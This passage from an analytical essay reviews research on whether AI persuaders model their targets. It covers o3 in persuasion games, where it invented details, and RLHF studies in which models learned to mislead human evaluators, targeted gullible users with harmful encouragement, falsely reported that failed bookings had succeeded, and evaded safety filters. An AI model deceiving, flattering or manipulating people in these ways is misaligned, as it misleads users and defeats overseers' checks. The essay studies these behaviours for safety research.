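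Richens and colleagues argue that Conant and Ashby proved only that, under strong assumptions, a good regulator has a deterministic policy, which the theorem then counts as the model. That policy may even give the same action in every state. If one confident pitch wins over every official, a proposer with a fixed habit of using it is a good regulator and therefore, in this sense, a "model" of them all.

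Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) give a more careful reformulation in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, and it gives less support to the slogan. They prove that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having and updating beliefs about its environment. They stress that the theorem permits this interpretation without forcing it, and that the attributed model need not match the true environment. An observer could attribute such beliefs to a cue-conditioned policy, but doing so would tell us little about how the policy works.

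The 2025 theorem of Richens and colleagues is much stronger. *World model* is a loose term, as *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) complains, but here it has an exact meaning: an approximation of the probability *P* that the environment moves to a given state after a given action. The agent receives goals made of up to *n* steps in sequence, or a choice between such sequences, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the agent's policy can then recover each probability with an error of at most

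√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The recovery works by offering the agent either-or goals. A competent agent pursues whichever alternative is more likely to succeed, so its choices reveal how the probabilities compare. If *P* is one half and δ is 0.1, the choices of an agent that handles goals of 51 steps give the probability to within about 0.11. For goals of two steps the bound is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful. Richens and colleagues tested a version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and it recovered the probabilities with low average error even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

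A narrow persuader meets few of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem covers agents that can pursue many goals of several steps and that see the whole state of a finite environment. The persuader seeks only approval, may write a single pitch and stop, and can't observe the official's mind. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops the assumption that the agent sees the whole state and requires less generality, but it still concerns agents that can pursue a range of goals.

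The second theorem in the paper by Richens and colleagues fits a one-shot persuader best, and it points the other way. For agents that care only about the next state, even perfect performance reveals nothing about the value of any individual transition probability. Such an agent isn't entirely ignorant, since its choice shows that no other action would have worked better. But a proposer can know that promising savings is its best opening without having any estimate of whether it works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

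If the proposer is a general agent that negotiates with officials for months in pursuit of many different ends, the first theorem comes closer to applying, and how officials respond is part of the environment the agent must have learned. Even then, the theorem establishes only the equivalent of a predictive selector model, which gives the chance of approval for a given pitch and situation. Richens and colleagues note that reaching new goals doesn't require an agent to know which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, while adapting to changed environments does. They also say the theorem shows that the policy contains a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

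Economists approach the question from the persuader's side. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who wants the just verdict. Both start from a 30 per cent chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so with no evidence she acquits everyone, and with complete evidence she convicts 30 per cent. The prosecutor can get more convictions with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. It reports "guilty" in 60 per cent of cases, and because half of those defendants are guilty, the judge convicts them all. She knows exactly how the investigation works and reasons correctly. Bayes's rule requires only that her beliefs average 30 per cent across the possible reports.

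The prosecutor's gain depends on knowing the judge's starting belief and her threshold. If she actually requires a 60 per cent chance of guilt, the same investigation yields no convictions, while one designed for her true threshold would yield convictions in 50 per cent of cases. Accurate knowledge of a selector can therefore help a persuader a great deal. But the theory assumes that the prosecutor has this knowledge, so it cannot show that persuasion requires it.

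A prosecutor who knew nothing about the judge could find a nearly optimal investigation by trial and error. The prosecutor starts with an honest investigation, raises the share of innocent people it flags by five percentage points at a time, and counts convictions over many cases at each step. Convictions rise to 58 per cent of defendants when the investigation flags 40 per cent of the innocent, then drop to zero at the next step, so the prosecutor returns to 40 per cent and stays there. This routine has no selector model by the belief-change test, because a prosecutor told that the judge had become stricter would change nothing until the convictions stopped. The 40 per cent figure still reflects her threshold fairly precisely.

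The other assumptions fit the official only in part. The receiver in these models is fully rational and understands the sender's strategy, an assumption Little (2023) makes throughout an overview of formal persuasion. An official who is impressed by a confident tone is easier to persuade. The usual version also lets the sender commit in advance to any rule for sending messages (Kamenica 2019), which a proposer has no obvious way to do. Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show that commitment is often unnecessary. Their sender privately runs tests and chooses which results to disclose in verifiable form. The receiver doesn't know how many tests were possible, and under general conditions the sender still does as well as with full commitment. This sender is closer to a proposer that works out several cost estimates and shows one of them to the official.

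### Deception with and without intention

Whether a proposer's misleading plans count as deception also depends on how much the proposer must represent. On the traditional philosophical account, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) uses a version suited to machines. A sender deceives a target about a claim if the sender intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the claim, and the sender does not believe it.

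Intention and belief are both defined by behaviour here. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that the claim was false. In one example, a fighter has a 90% chance of being strong and chooses whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice and wants to attack only if the fighter is weak. The fighter gains 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for acting in line with its strength, which means defending if strong and retreating if weak. A weak fighter that retreats reveals its weakness and gets only 1, so it defends and gets 2. If the opponent were certain not to attack, the weak fighter would retreat and get 3. It therefore defends in order to prevent the attack, and in doing so it deceives the opponent.

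A proposer with a fixed habit of promising savings fails the intention condition, because it would make the promise even if approval were guaranteed. But this result depends on holding its training fixed. If developers had retrained the proposer from the start with approval guaranteed, the ratings would never have favoured the habit, and it might not exist. So the model in use does not intend to win approval, but the model and its training together behave somewhat as if they did. In CoinRun, Ward and colleagues test the finished agent, which seems the right choice for predicting what that agent will do next.

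The alternative is to define deception without intention. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who studies how signals evolve, proposed in 2010 that a signal deceives when it systematically moves the receiver's probabilities in the wrong direction, in a way that benefits the sender and harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis (2019) explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that the sender's benefit excludes accidents, as intention does in the traditional account. If misleading benefits the sender, something such as natural selection reinforces it. A deceptive orchid fits this account well. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional definition of this kind for AI systems because the field has not settled whether attributing intentions to them is useful.

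Fallis and Lewis accept the general view but think Skyrms's version is too broad. He counts a signal as misleading if it raises the probability of any false state. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups and you turn over an empty one. The probability for each remaining cup, including the wrong one, rises from a third to a half, even though you have learned something. Fallis and Lewis would count a signal as misleading only if it makes the receiver's probabilities less accurate overall. Skyrms also measures the sender's benefit by comparing its payoff with what it would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, full knowledge would earn it 0, and an uninformative signal would earn it 12. Nothing in that game reinforces the misleading signal, so it may still be an accident.

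Tightening the definition creates another problem. Some female fireflies imitate the mating signal of another species and eat the males that respond. Once the males have adjusted their behaviour to the mimics, the signal correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, so under the stricter definition it misleads nobody. Fallis and Lewis accepted this conclusion in 2019 but later changed their minds, and *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers an account of what signals mean under which mimicry does mislead. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez objects to functional accounts more generally because they examine signals one at a time. A sender and receiver with partly different interests may share a way of communicating that serves both about equally well, even though some of its individual signals still count as deceptive. An executive summary that groups two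 similar plans together might be an example.

On the functional account, whether the proposer deceives the official depends on reinforcement. If a frozen proposer happens to omit an unfavourable year and she picks that draft once, she has been unlucky. If training rewarded such omissions until the proposer made them regularly, it deceives her in the functional sense, even if it has no representation of her. The intentional account would not count that second case as deception. The distinction matters in practice because training can remove a habit of omitting the year, but a system that intends to win her approval may look for another way to get it. When Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and the user suggested an apple for breakfast, it agreed that an apple was a good choice and then hinted at a yellow tropical fruit that monkeys love.

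## Can an AI persuade people it does not model?

Moore and colleagues tested this with a game called MindGames, in which they could withhold information about the target from the persuader and see whether the persuasion still worked. They compared human persuaders with o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025.

### A game in which full disclosure fails

A persuader and a target exchange text messages about three proposals on a topic such as AI policy, ocean energy or school lunches. Each proposal raises, lowers or leaves unchanged each of three things, for nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, and the target starts out knowing five. The target likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each of the three things. The target scores a proposal by adding a point for every welcome effect it knows about and subtracting one for every unwelcome effect, and prefers the proposal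 with the highest score. The persuader wins if the target's final choice is the proposal the persuader was assigned.

A computer search picked out games in which neither silence nor full disclosure works. In a traffic-plan version of such a game, the official wants faster journeys, cleaner air and more local trade, and the persuader wants her to choose plan A.

| Plan | Good or bad effects she knows | Effects she doesn't know | Score at the start | Score after two chosen facts | Score after all the facts |
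|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Faster journeys | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | None | Faster journeys, cleaner air | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | More trade | Dirtier air | 1 | 0 | 0 |

She starts out preferring C. If the persuader only praises A, she rates A and C equally. If it tells her that A speeds up journeys and that C makes the air dirtier, she switches to A, but if it also tells her about B, she chooses B. The persuader therefore has to disclose two particular facts and withhold two others, and which facts those are depends on what she already knows and wants.

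Guessing rarely works. A persuader that reveals *n* facts at random, with repeats allowed, wins with probability

(7/9)<sup>*n*</sup> · [1 − 2(6/7)<sup>*n*</sup> + (5/7)<sup>*n*</sup>]

The first factor is the chance of never revealing a harmful fact, and the bracket is the chance of revealing both useful facts, given that no harmful one is revealed. Their product peaks at 7.5 per cent when *n* is 6.

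In the *revealed* condition, the persuader sees what the target knows and values, and can win with a single message. In the *hidden* condition, it has to find this out, for example by asking.

The three experiments use different targets. In the first, the target is a bot that answers questions truthfully, volunteers no information and changes its choice only in response to facts. In the second, the targets are people who play a role with assigned values and earn a bonus for choosing well by those values. In the third, the targets are people who act on their own values, which Moore and colleagues estimated beforehand from a survey.

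| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 wins | Human persuaders win | Games (o3 / human) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% | about 200 / 202 |
| Rational bot | Revealed | 65% | 22% | about 200 / 199 |
| People in assigned roles | Hidden | 51% | 34% | 43 / 44 |
| People in assigned roles | Revealed | 66% | 35% | 35 / 62 |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% | 23 / 57 |
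| People with their own values | Revealed | 94% | 54% | 18 / 48 |

When the bot's knowledge and values were hidden, o3 did no better than chance. In one transcript, o3 opened by telling the bot that proposal A would speed up the development of language models and raise public trust in them, both of which the bot disliked. o3 didn't ask about the bot's preferences until its fourth message. It later claimed that the proposals' effects on safety were about ten units, although the game specifies only the direction of each effect.

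The averages are consistent with this. In hidden games against the bot, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values 4.7 times and made 5.3 disclosures. Human persuaders asked 6.1 times and made 2.5 disclosures, close to the two that a perfect player needs.

o3 almost stopped asking questions when it played against people. In the hidden games, it averaged 0.4 questions and 4.4 disclosures per game when people played assigned roles, and 0.6 questions and 5.1 disclosures when they used their own values. It still won about half of these games. Its win rates were higher than those of human persuaders, who asked more and disclosed less, but the differences were not statistically significant.

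### Does persuasion without questions mean persuasion without a model?

Moore and colleagues conclude that persuasion does not require planning theory of mind, the ability to plan what to say to someone based on an understanding of their mental states. They argue that o3 persuaded people despite showing no sign of this ability where the game required it. There is good evidence that o3 persuaded people, but the claim that it showed no sign of planning theory of mind is open to several objections.

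To win a hidden game against the bot, a player must find out what the target knows and wants, then work out which facts would change its choice. When the bot's states were revealed, o3 was much better than people at the second step, winning 65 per cent of games to their 22 per cent. So o3 could use a description of its target to choose what to say, which is roughly what the belief-change test checks for. It was bad at getting that description from an uncommunicative target.

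Human targets volunteer more information than the bot does. In one of the ocean-energy games, a target told o3 that the health of the oceans mattered most to them, and o3 immediately presented its proposal as the choice for someone who puts oceans first. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that such remarks can make a hidden game much like a revealed one. An AI that asks no questions may still be building a model of its target from what the target says.

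A replay of the transcripts gives some evidence that o3 was doing something else. Moore and colleagues calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after receiving the same facts as the human targets. In the hidden assigned-role games, o3 would have won only 2 per cent of the time, compared with its actual 51 per cent. This suggests that it seldom gave people the facts that an accurate model of them would have recommended. But the human persuaders' transcripts would also have won only 2 per cent of the time, and other people had won 29 per cent of the time against the bot when no other method worked. The low figure therefore shows that people can be won over in ways that don't work on the bot, but not that a persuader is unable to plan around a target's beliefs.

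Some of those ways are harmless. When two proposals tie, the bot sticks with its earlier favourite, whereas a person may go along with the persuader because it makes no difference to them. Across the assigned-role games, human targets made the bot's choice 61 per cent of the time, and in another 20 per cent they chose something equally good given what they knew. In the remaining 19 per cent they chose something that was actually better for them than the bot's choice, and they almost never did worse than the bot.

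This doesn't mean that the persuader served them well, because persuasion can leave someone better off than before and still keep them from the best option. In the traffic example, moving the official from C to A raises her true score from 0 to 1, but B would have given her 2. In every game, a fully informed target would reject the persuader's proposal for another one.

In the third experiment, o3 also invented details. It told one target that its preferred ocean-energy proposal used floating units with light moorings, and that 2 per cent of revenue would fund the restoration of kelp beds and coral. The game's materials listed only whether each proposal would raise or lower things like marine health. Invented details like these could appeal to almost any listener who cares about the sea.

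Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned to associate saying a lot with reward, or may repeat familiar arguments on a topic without tailoring them to the listener. Their analysis gives little support to the simplest version of the first idea. In the assigned-role games, controlling for persuader type and condition, the number of distinct facts disclosed had no clear relation to success, and longer messages were associated with less success. But the game had only nine facts, so quantity had little room to matter.

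They also list reasons besides weak planning and memory why o3 might have failed against the bot. The model may have had trouble keeping track of what it knew, and GPT-4o, which interpreted incoming messages for the bot, made errors. In a check of 74 messages from all three experiments, a human rater found 34 that disclosed something, and GPT-4o missed 8 of them. Such errors would have hindered human persuaders too, so they can't easily explain why o3 did worse.

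### How much weight the 94 per cent can bear

For the second and third experiments, Moore and colleagues excluded games in which the target's first choice did not fit the target's assigned or estimated values. The rule is reasonable, since such games can't show whether the persuader responded to those values. But it removed 182 of 413 games in the second experiment and 224 of 422 in the third. Unfinished games were also excluded. In the third experiment, the rule removed three-quarters of o3's completed games and about half of the human persuaders'.

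The 94 per cent is therefore 17 wins out of 18, and the 43 per cent is 10 out of 23. If the games were independent, the 95 per cent confidence intervals would be about 74 to 99 per cent and 26 to 63 per cent, respectively. These intervals don't overlap, which suggests a real gap, but the result depends on which games were excluded. In the model fitted to the selected games, o3's odds of winning were about 22 times higher when the target's states were revealed. With all completed games included, the estimate falls to 1.8 times and is no longer statistically significant.

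Including all completed games has the opposite effect on the comparison with people, making o3's lead over human persuaders in the third experiment's hidden condition significant even after correction for testing several hypotheses. Some of the restored targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, so the larger sample isn't better in every respect. The evidence that o3 persuades people without being told about them is therefore stronger than the evidence that telling it about them helps.

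Still, revealing the target's states raised o3's success rate in all three experiments, though not significantly in the second. Information about a target probably helps o3 even when o3 can win without it, but 18 games are too few to show how much.

All of this concerns one model from 2025, o3. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) reported the same pattern against the bot for an older OpenAI model, o1-preview, which won 78 per cent of revealed games and did not significantly beat chance in hidden ones. Newer models may be different. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could plan a series of actions that would give other agents particular beliefs without conversation. An agent might do this by making some evidence easy to find and suppressing the rest. The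 best current models could do it, and did better when the intended belief was not deceptive. A newer model's success at persuasion could therefore come from this kind of planning, even if o3's did not.

### Personal data against facts

Much more evidence comes from political conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 adults in Britain each discussed a political issue with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference, in points, between their final ratings and those of a control group.

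Some models received personal information about the participant. This included at least the person's starting attitude and a written explanation of it, and later versions added details such as age, education and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average across all methods, and no single method added as much as one point. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size but with different training differed by 3.5 points.

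Two other instructions that depended especially on attention to the individual did worse than the plain instruction. *Deep canvassing* starts by drawing out the person's own views, and *moral reframing* fits the argument to the person's values.

These results suggest that a detailed model of the individual is fairly unimportant, but one of the training methods complicates that conclusion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief. At each turn, an ordinary language model wrote at least 12 candidate replies (20 in the last experiment), and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive, a method called best-of-*n* selection. This added 2.32 points for open-source models. It raised a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version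 of GPT-4o.

The reward model chose the replies by estimating how a listener would respond, so it was a predictive model of the listener. The model that wrote the replies didn't need to make that estimate. By contrast, training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The answer can therefore differ between a proposer and the system it belongs to. If the official's proposer writes plans without modeling her, but a critic that has learned to predict approval shortens the list before she sees it, the list can still be highly persuasive. Inspecting the proposer would reveal no model of her. Drexler's open agency uses critics to help people choose, so it matters whether those critics predict how good a plan is or whether people will approve of it.

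For commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively, selecting replies with a reward model added only 0.63 points on average. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to select from.

The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. For the open-source models, the reward model reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. When GPT-4o (the March 2025 version) was told to concentrate on information, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. A large Llama model told to use fabricated information made more inaccurate claims but was not significantly more persuasive. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a way of exploiting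 gullible listeners.

The personalization result compares conversations in which the model had a profile with conversations in which it didn't. In both, participants told the model what they thought, for seven turns on average. The reward model also read the conversation so far before it picked a reply. The 0.43 points therefore measure what a profile adds once the person is already talking, not what the model would lose if it couldn't adapt to the person at all.

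Another comparison in the same research suggests the loss might be considerable. Conversations with two of the models were 41 and 52 per cent more persuasive than a single 200-word message by the same model. Some of that difference may come from answering the person's actual objections, which would require at least a rough model of what they believe, and some may come from having room for more facts, but the experiments don't separate these effects.

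### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the importance of facts by comparing AI models with people who persuade for a living or for sport. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included champion debaters, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the experiments on political attitudes, AI models instructed to provide information beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9.

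In another experiment, compared with a control conversation, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

The AI's advantage seems to come largely from speed and volume. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the experimenters made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and pace, its average number of checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over debaters who had since trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted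 for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect.

None of this requires knowing anything about the particular listener. The human persuaders' reports of their methods are consistent with that. They said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and reflective listening than on facts in 71 per cent of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones.

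Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why more claims persuade more. Each claim might add a little, people might take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list might be more likely to contain an argument that this listener is receptive to. If the third reason is right, the conversation is a kind of best-of-*n* selection by the listener, and the persuader can supply 37 claims without needing to know which one will work.

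One comparison hints that knowledge of people may still help a persuader. After training, the debaters made about 4.6 claims per conversation, inferred from a reported increase of 1.6 claims, or 54 per cent. The slowed-down AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Across all conversations in the first two experiments, human persuaders were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at an equal number of claims, though the confidence interval just includes zero. The humans may have chosen claims that suited the listener, but they may also have written better or seemed more human.

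The persuaders and listeners in these conversations were also strangers to each other. Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders the audience already knows and trusts. A consultant who has worked with the official for ten years knows more about her than any debater could learn in 15 minutes.

### When does knowing the person help?

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence that personalization makes AI more persuasive, in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They randomly assigned 900 participants to short structured debates with either a person or GPT-4, and gave some of the opponents details such as the participant's age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with those details had 81 per cent higher odds than a human opponent of increasing the participant's agreement with its side. Its lead was smaller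 and not statistically significant when it lacked them.

A modest benefit from personalization is compatible with both this result and the gain of 0.43 points, because the studies measure different things. The 81 per cent figure compares GPT-4 that had personal details with human debaters, so it doesn't measure how much the details added to GPT-4's own performance. GPT-4's lead over humans was significant with the details and not significant without them, but that doesn't establish that the two leads differ. The 81 per cent estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 26 to 161 per cent.

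The benefit of knowing the individual may also vary between settings. Suppose a persuader can promise either savings or grandeur, and each promise works on only one type of official. If nine in ten officials want savings, a persuader that knows nothing about the individual official can promise savings to everyone and succeed 90 per cent of the time. Knowing exactly what each official wants would add ten percentage points in that case, and fifty if officials were evenly split.

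The games against the rational bot are close to the evenly split case, because the bot's values vary from game to game and no single pitch suits most of them. Political conversation in Britain seems closer to the case where one pitch suits most people, since an argument rich in facts persuades many kinds of people. The kind of information also matters. In the revealed condition of MindGames, the persuader learned what the target knew and wanted regarding the choice at hand. Age and party are much weaker clues to what will change someone's mind about a particular policy.

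A direct test would keep the model and the issues fixed and vary only the profile. The model would receive the true profile of some participants, someone else's profile for others, and no profile for the rest. If it persuaded better with the true profile than with someone else's, it would be using what it had learned about the person, not just writing differently because it had a profile. The experiment should also compare single messages with conversations, because people who reply supply much of the missing information. The official's case is closer to the single message, since she reads twenty finished plans and says nothing to the proposer while it writes. An accurate profile of her could therefore help the proposer by more than the 0.43 points measured in conversation.

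## What does training on approval alone teach?

The developer can still train the proposer on the official's verdicts after she has chosen. Suppose it collects ratings from hundreds of officials and gives the proposer only a score for each plan, without explaining who the officials are or why they preferred one plan to another. Whether the proposer can learn to exploit particular officials then depends largely on whether their requests reveal anything about them.

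### How ratings change a model

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a theoretical paper on models' tendency to endorse users' false beliefs, starts from the usual training objective. The model earns reward for highly rated answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The best possible policy under this objective has a well-known form. It gives answer *y* to request *x* with probability proportional to

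π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) · exp( *r*(*x*, *y*) / λ )

where π<sub>0</sub> is the starting model, *r* is the average reward for that answer to that request, and λ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a draft is either confident or hesitant, and confidence adds a fixed amount Δ to its reward. Training then multiplies the odds of a confident draft by exp(Δ/λ). If Δ is 1 and the starting model sounds confident in 10 per cent of its drafts, the trained model sounds confident in 45 per cent when λ is 0.5 and in 86 per cent when λ is 0.25.

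Now suppose that 2 per cent of raters give flattery an extra point and the rest deduct one. If the requests all look alike, only the average of −0.96 matters, so training makes flattery rarer for everyone. If some phrase in the request reliably identifies the 2 per cent, the average for requests with that phrase is +1, and the model learns to flatter only those people. This result doesn't depend on the size of the minority, although a model may need longer to learn from rare examples.

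The phrase doesn't have to be a perfect marker of who likes flattery. If 90 per cent of the people who like flattery use it, and 1 per cent of the others do, then about 65 per cent of those who use it like flattery. Their average approval is still positive, at 0.29, so the model flatters all of them, including the roughly one third who can't stand it.

### Raters who leave no cues

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment with unknown raters. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they trained two models with about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. They gave the models no description of the people who would later judge the results.

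In the question task, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Its reward came from one of two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues observed how students checked code. Because the students wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, almost as strongly as human verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

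Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each answer and ten minutes for each program, and earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
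| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in difficulty can't explain the rise. In the first row, the readers' judgments after training were less accurate than a coin toss.

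Careless evaluation doesn't seem to explain the results either. Readers used their full three minutes in both conditions, and students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

The untrained model's arguments often had obvious flaws, such as starting in favour of answer A and ending in favour of B. The trained model stuck to one answer and supported it with invented statistics that readers found authoritative. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code with fewer helper functions, so students relied more on their own tests, and its incorrect programs could pass all of those tests.

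Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the tests people write. A simpler explanation also fits: training rewarded programs for handling easy inputs, and such programs will pass almost anyone's easy tests. The model would not have needed any information about the students, because they had the same weakness as the stand-in.

A detector for deliberately planted sabotage worked well on a model with a hidden trigger but did little better than chance on the trained programmer. The programmer may have no internal signal that corresponds to deceiving someone, or a detector built for one kind of misbehaviour may miss another.

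### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran part of the experiment and dispute what it shows in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that their trained models chose the same answer letter about 98 per cent of the time, whatever the question. The code had cut the passages so short that GPT-4o judged 86 to 88 per cent of them to lack enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passages during training.

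If a model can't find the right answer and its grader can't check the answers it gives, training on the grader's approval can only make the model better at sounding right. In the regression formula, the covariance between merit and rating is then close to zero, so selecting for high ratings increases only appeal.

Chandna and colleagues then supplied the full passages, switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and had the model reason before it answered. With the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. However, it no longer fell as reward rose, so the result did not meet their definition of reward hacking. They conclude that the original result is fragile.

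That last comparison doesn't directly test the original claim. Wen and colleagues claimed that approval rose while accuracy stayed the same, which doesn't require accuracy to fall. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the study with human judges, so we don't know whether people would have found their model's wrong answers more convincing.

The original team's reply was published with an earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argue that popular training software often truncates inputs, and that a grader without the passage imitates a person who has no time to read it. The second point describes many busy officials fairly well. But the judges in the human study did have the passage, and a grader that never sees it is an extreme version of someone in a hurry.

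The programming result has held up better so far. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense programs. The critics still write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the programming effect, and they accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can make wrong work more convincing when the grader can't check it, but it is weak evidence of how often ordinary training does so.

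### Raters who leave cues

Williams, Carroll (also one of the critics above) and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied models whose users rate them. A user's messages can reveal a lot about what that user will reward.

The experimenters started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and let it talk to simulated users. A second language model played each user and rated the replies. The experimenters marked the highest-rated conversations with a thumbs-up and the lowest-rated ones with a thumbs-down. They trained the model toward the thumbs-up conversations and away from the thumbs-down ones, then repeated the process with new conversations from the updated model. The training signal contained no explanation of why a user had liked a reply.

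There were four settings:

- In *therapy-talk*, users describe a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence, and reward support for it. The model learned to encourage them.
- In *booking-assistance*, the booking tool fails, but users can't see the error and dislike hearing about it. The model learned to claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or ask whether the user really wanted to travel.
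- In *action-advice*, users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and later give better ratings if they try it and enjoy it. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- In *political-questions*, users reveal their opinions through their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

When every simulated user was *gameable*, meaning liable to give good ratings in return for harmful behaviour, these habits appeared within a few rounds. Similar training also made Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters misbehave. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in *action-advice* is unrealistic, and that few people seeking therapy would reward such advice.

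The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Background descriptions implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving the rest appropriate advice. In one pair of nearly identical requests, changing the description of the user's character changed the reply. The result also held when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible, so the model needed only some detail that correlated with the ratings.

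The calculation with the marked 2 per cent predicts this. Williams and colleagues draw the same contrast with paid annotators. A model usually has no information about which annotator will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators on average. The exception is an annotator who also holds the conversation, since their messages can reveal what they reward.

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reproduces the contrast in a more recent experiment. It trains models for user satisfaction on a mixed population and finds targeting similar to that in Williams and colleagues' work. It contrasts this with training in which users' desire for validation is hidden, which it describes as the default for training empathetic models. A model can't single out people whose wishes it can't detect, and the paper's title suggests that such a model lowers its standards for all users instead.

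### Mitigations that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried adding ordinary safety examples to every round of training. Even at as much as 75 per cent of the data, these did little to reduce the harm in *therapy-talk*. They did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already poor at finding the problem, since the model trained with 2 per cent of users gameable scored no differently from the original.

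Next, they had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones from the training data. They tried giving it a plain instruction, a set of written principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and they also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In *therapy-talk* and *political-questions*, the model could still become consistently harmful after training only on borderline conversations that the filter had passed.

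In *booking-assistance*, filtering stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, the model talked users out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users would eventually discover a missing reservation, but they might never suspect a remark about the weather.

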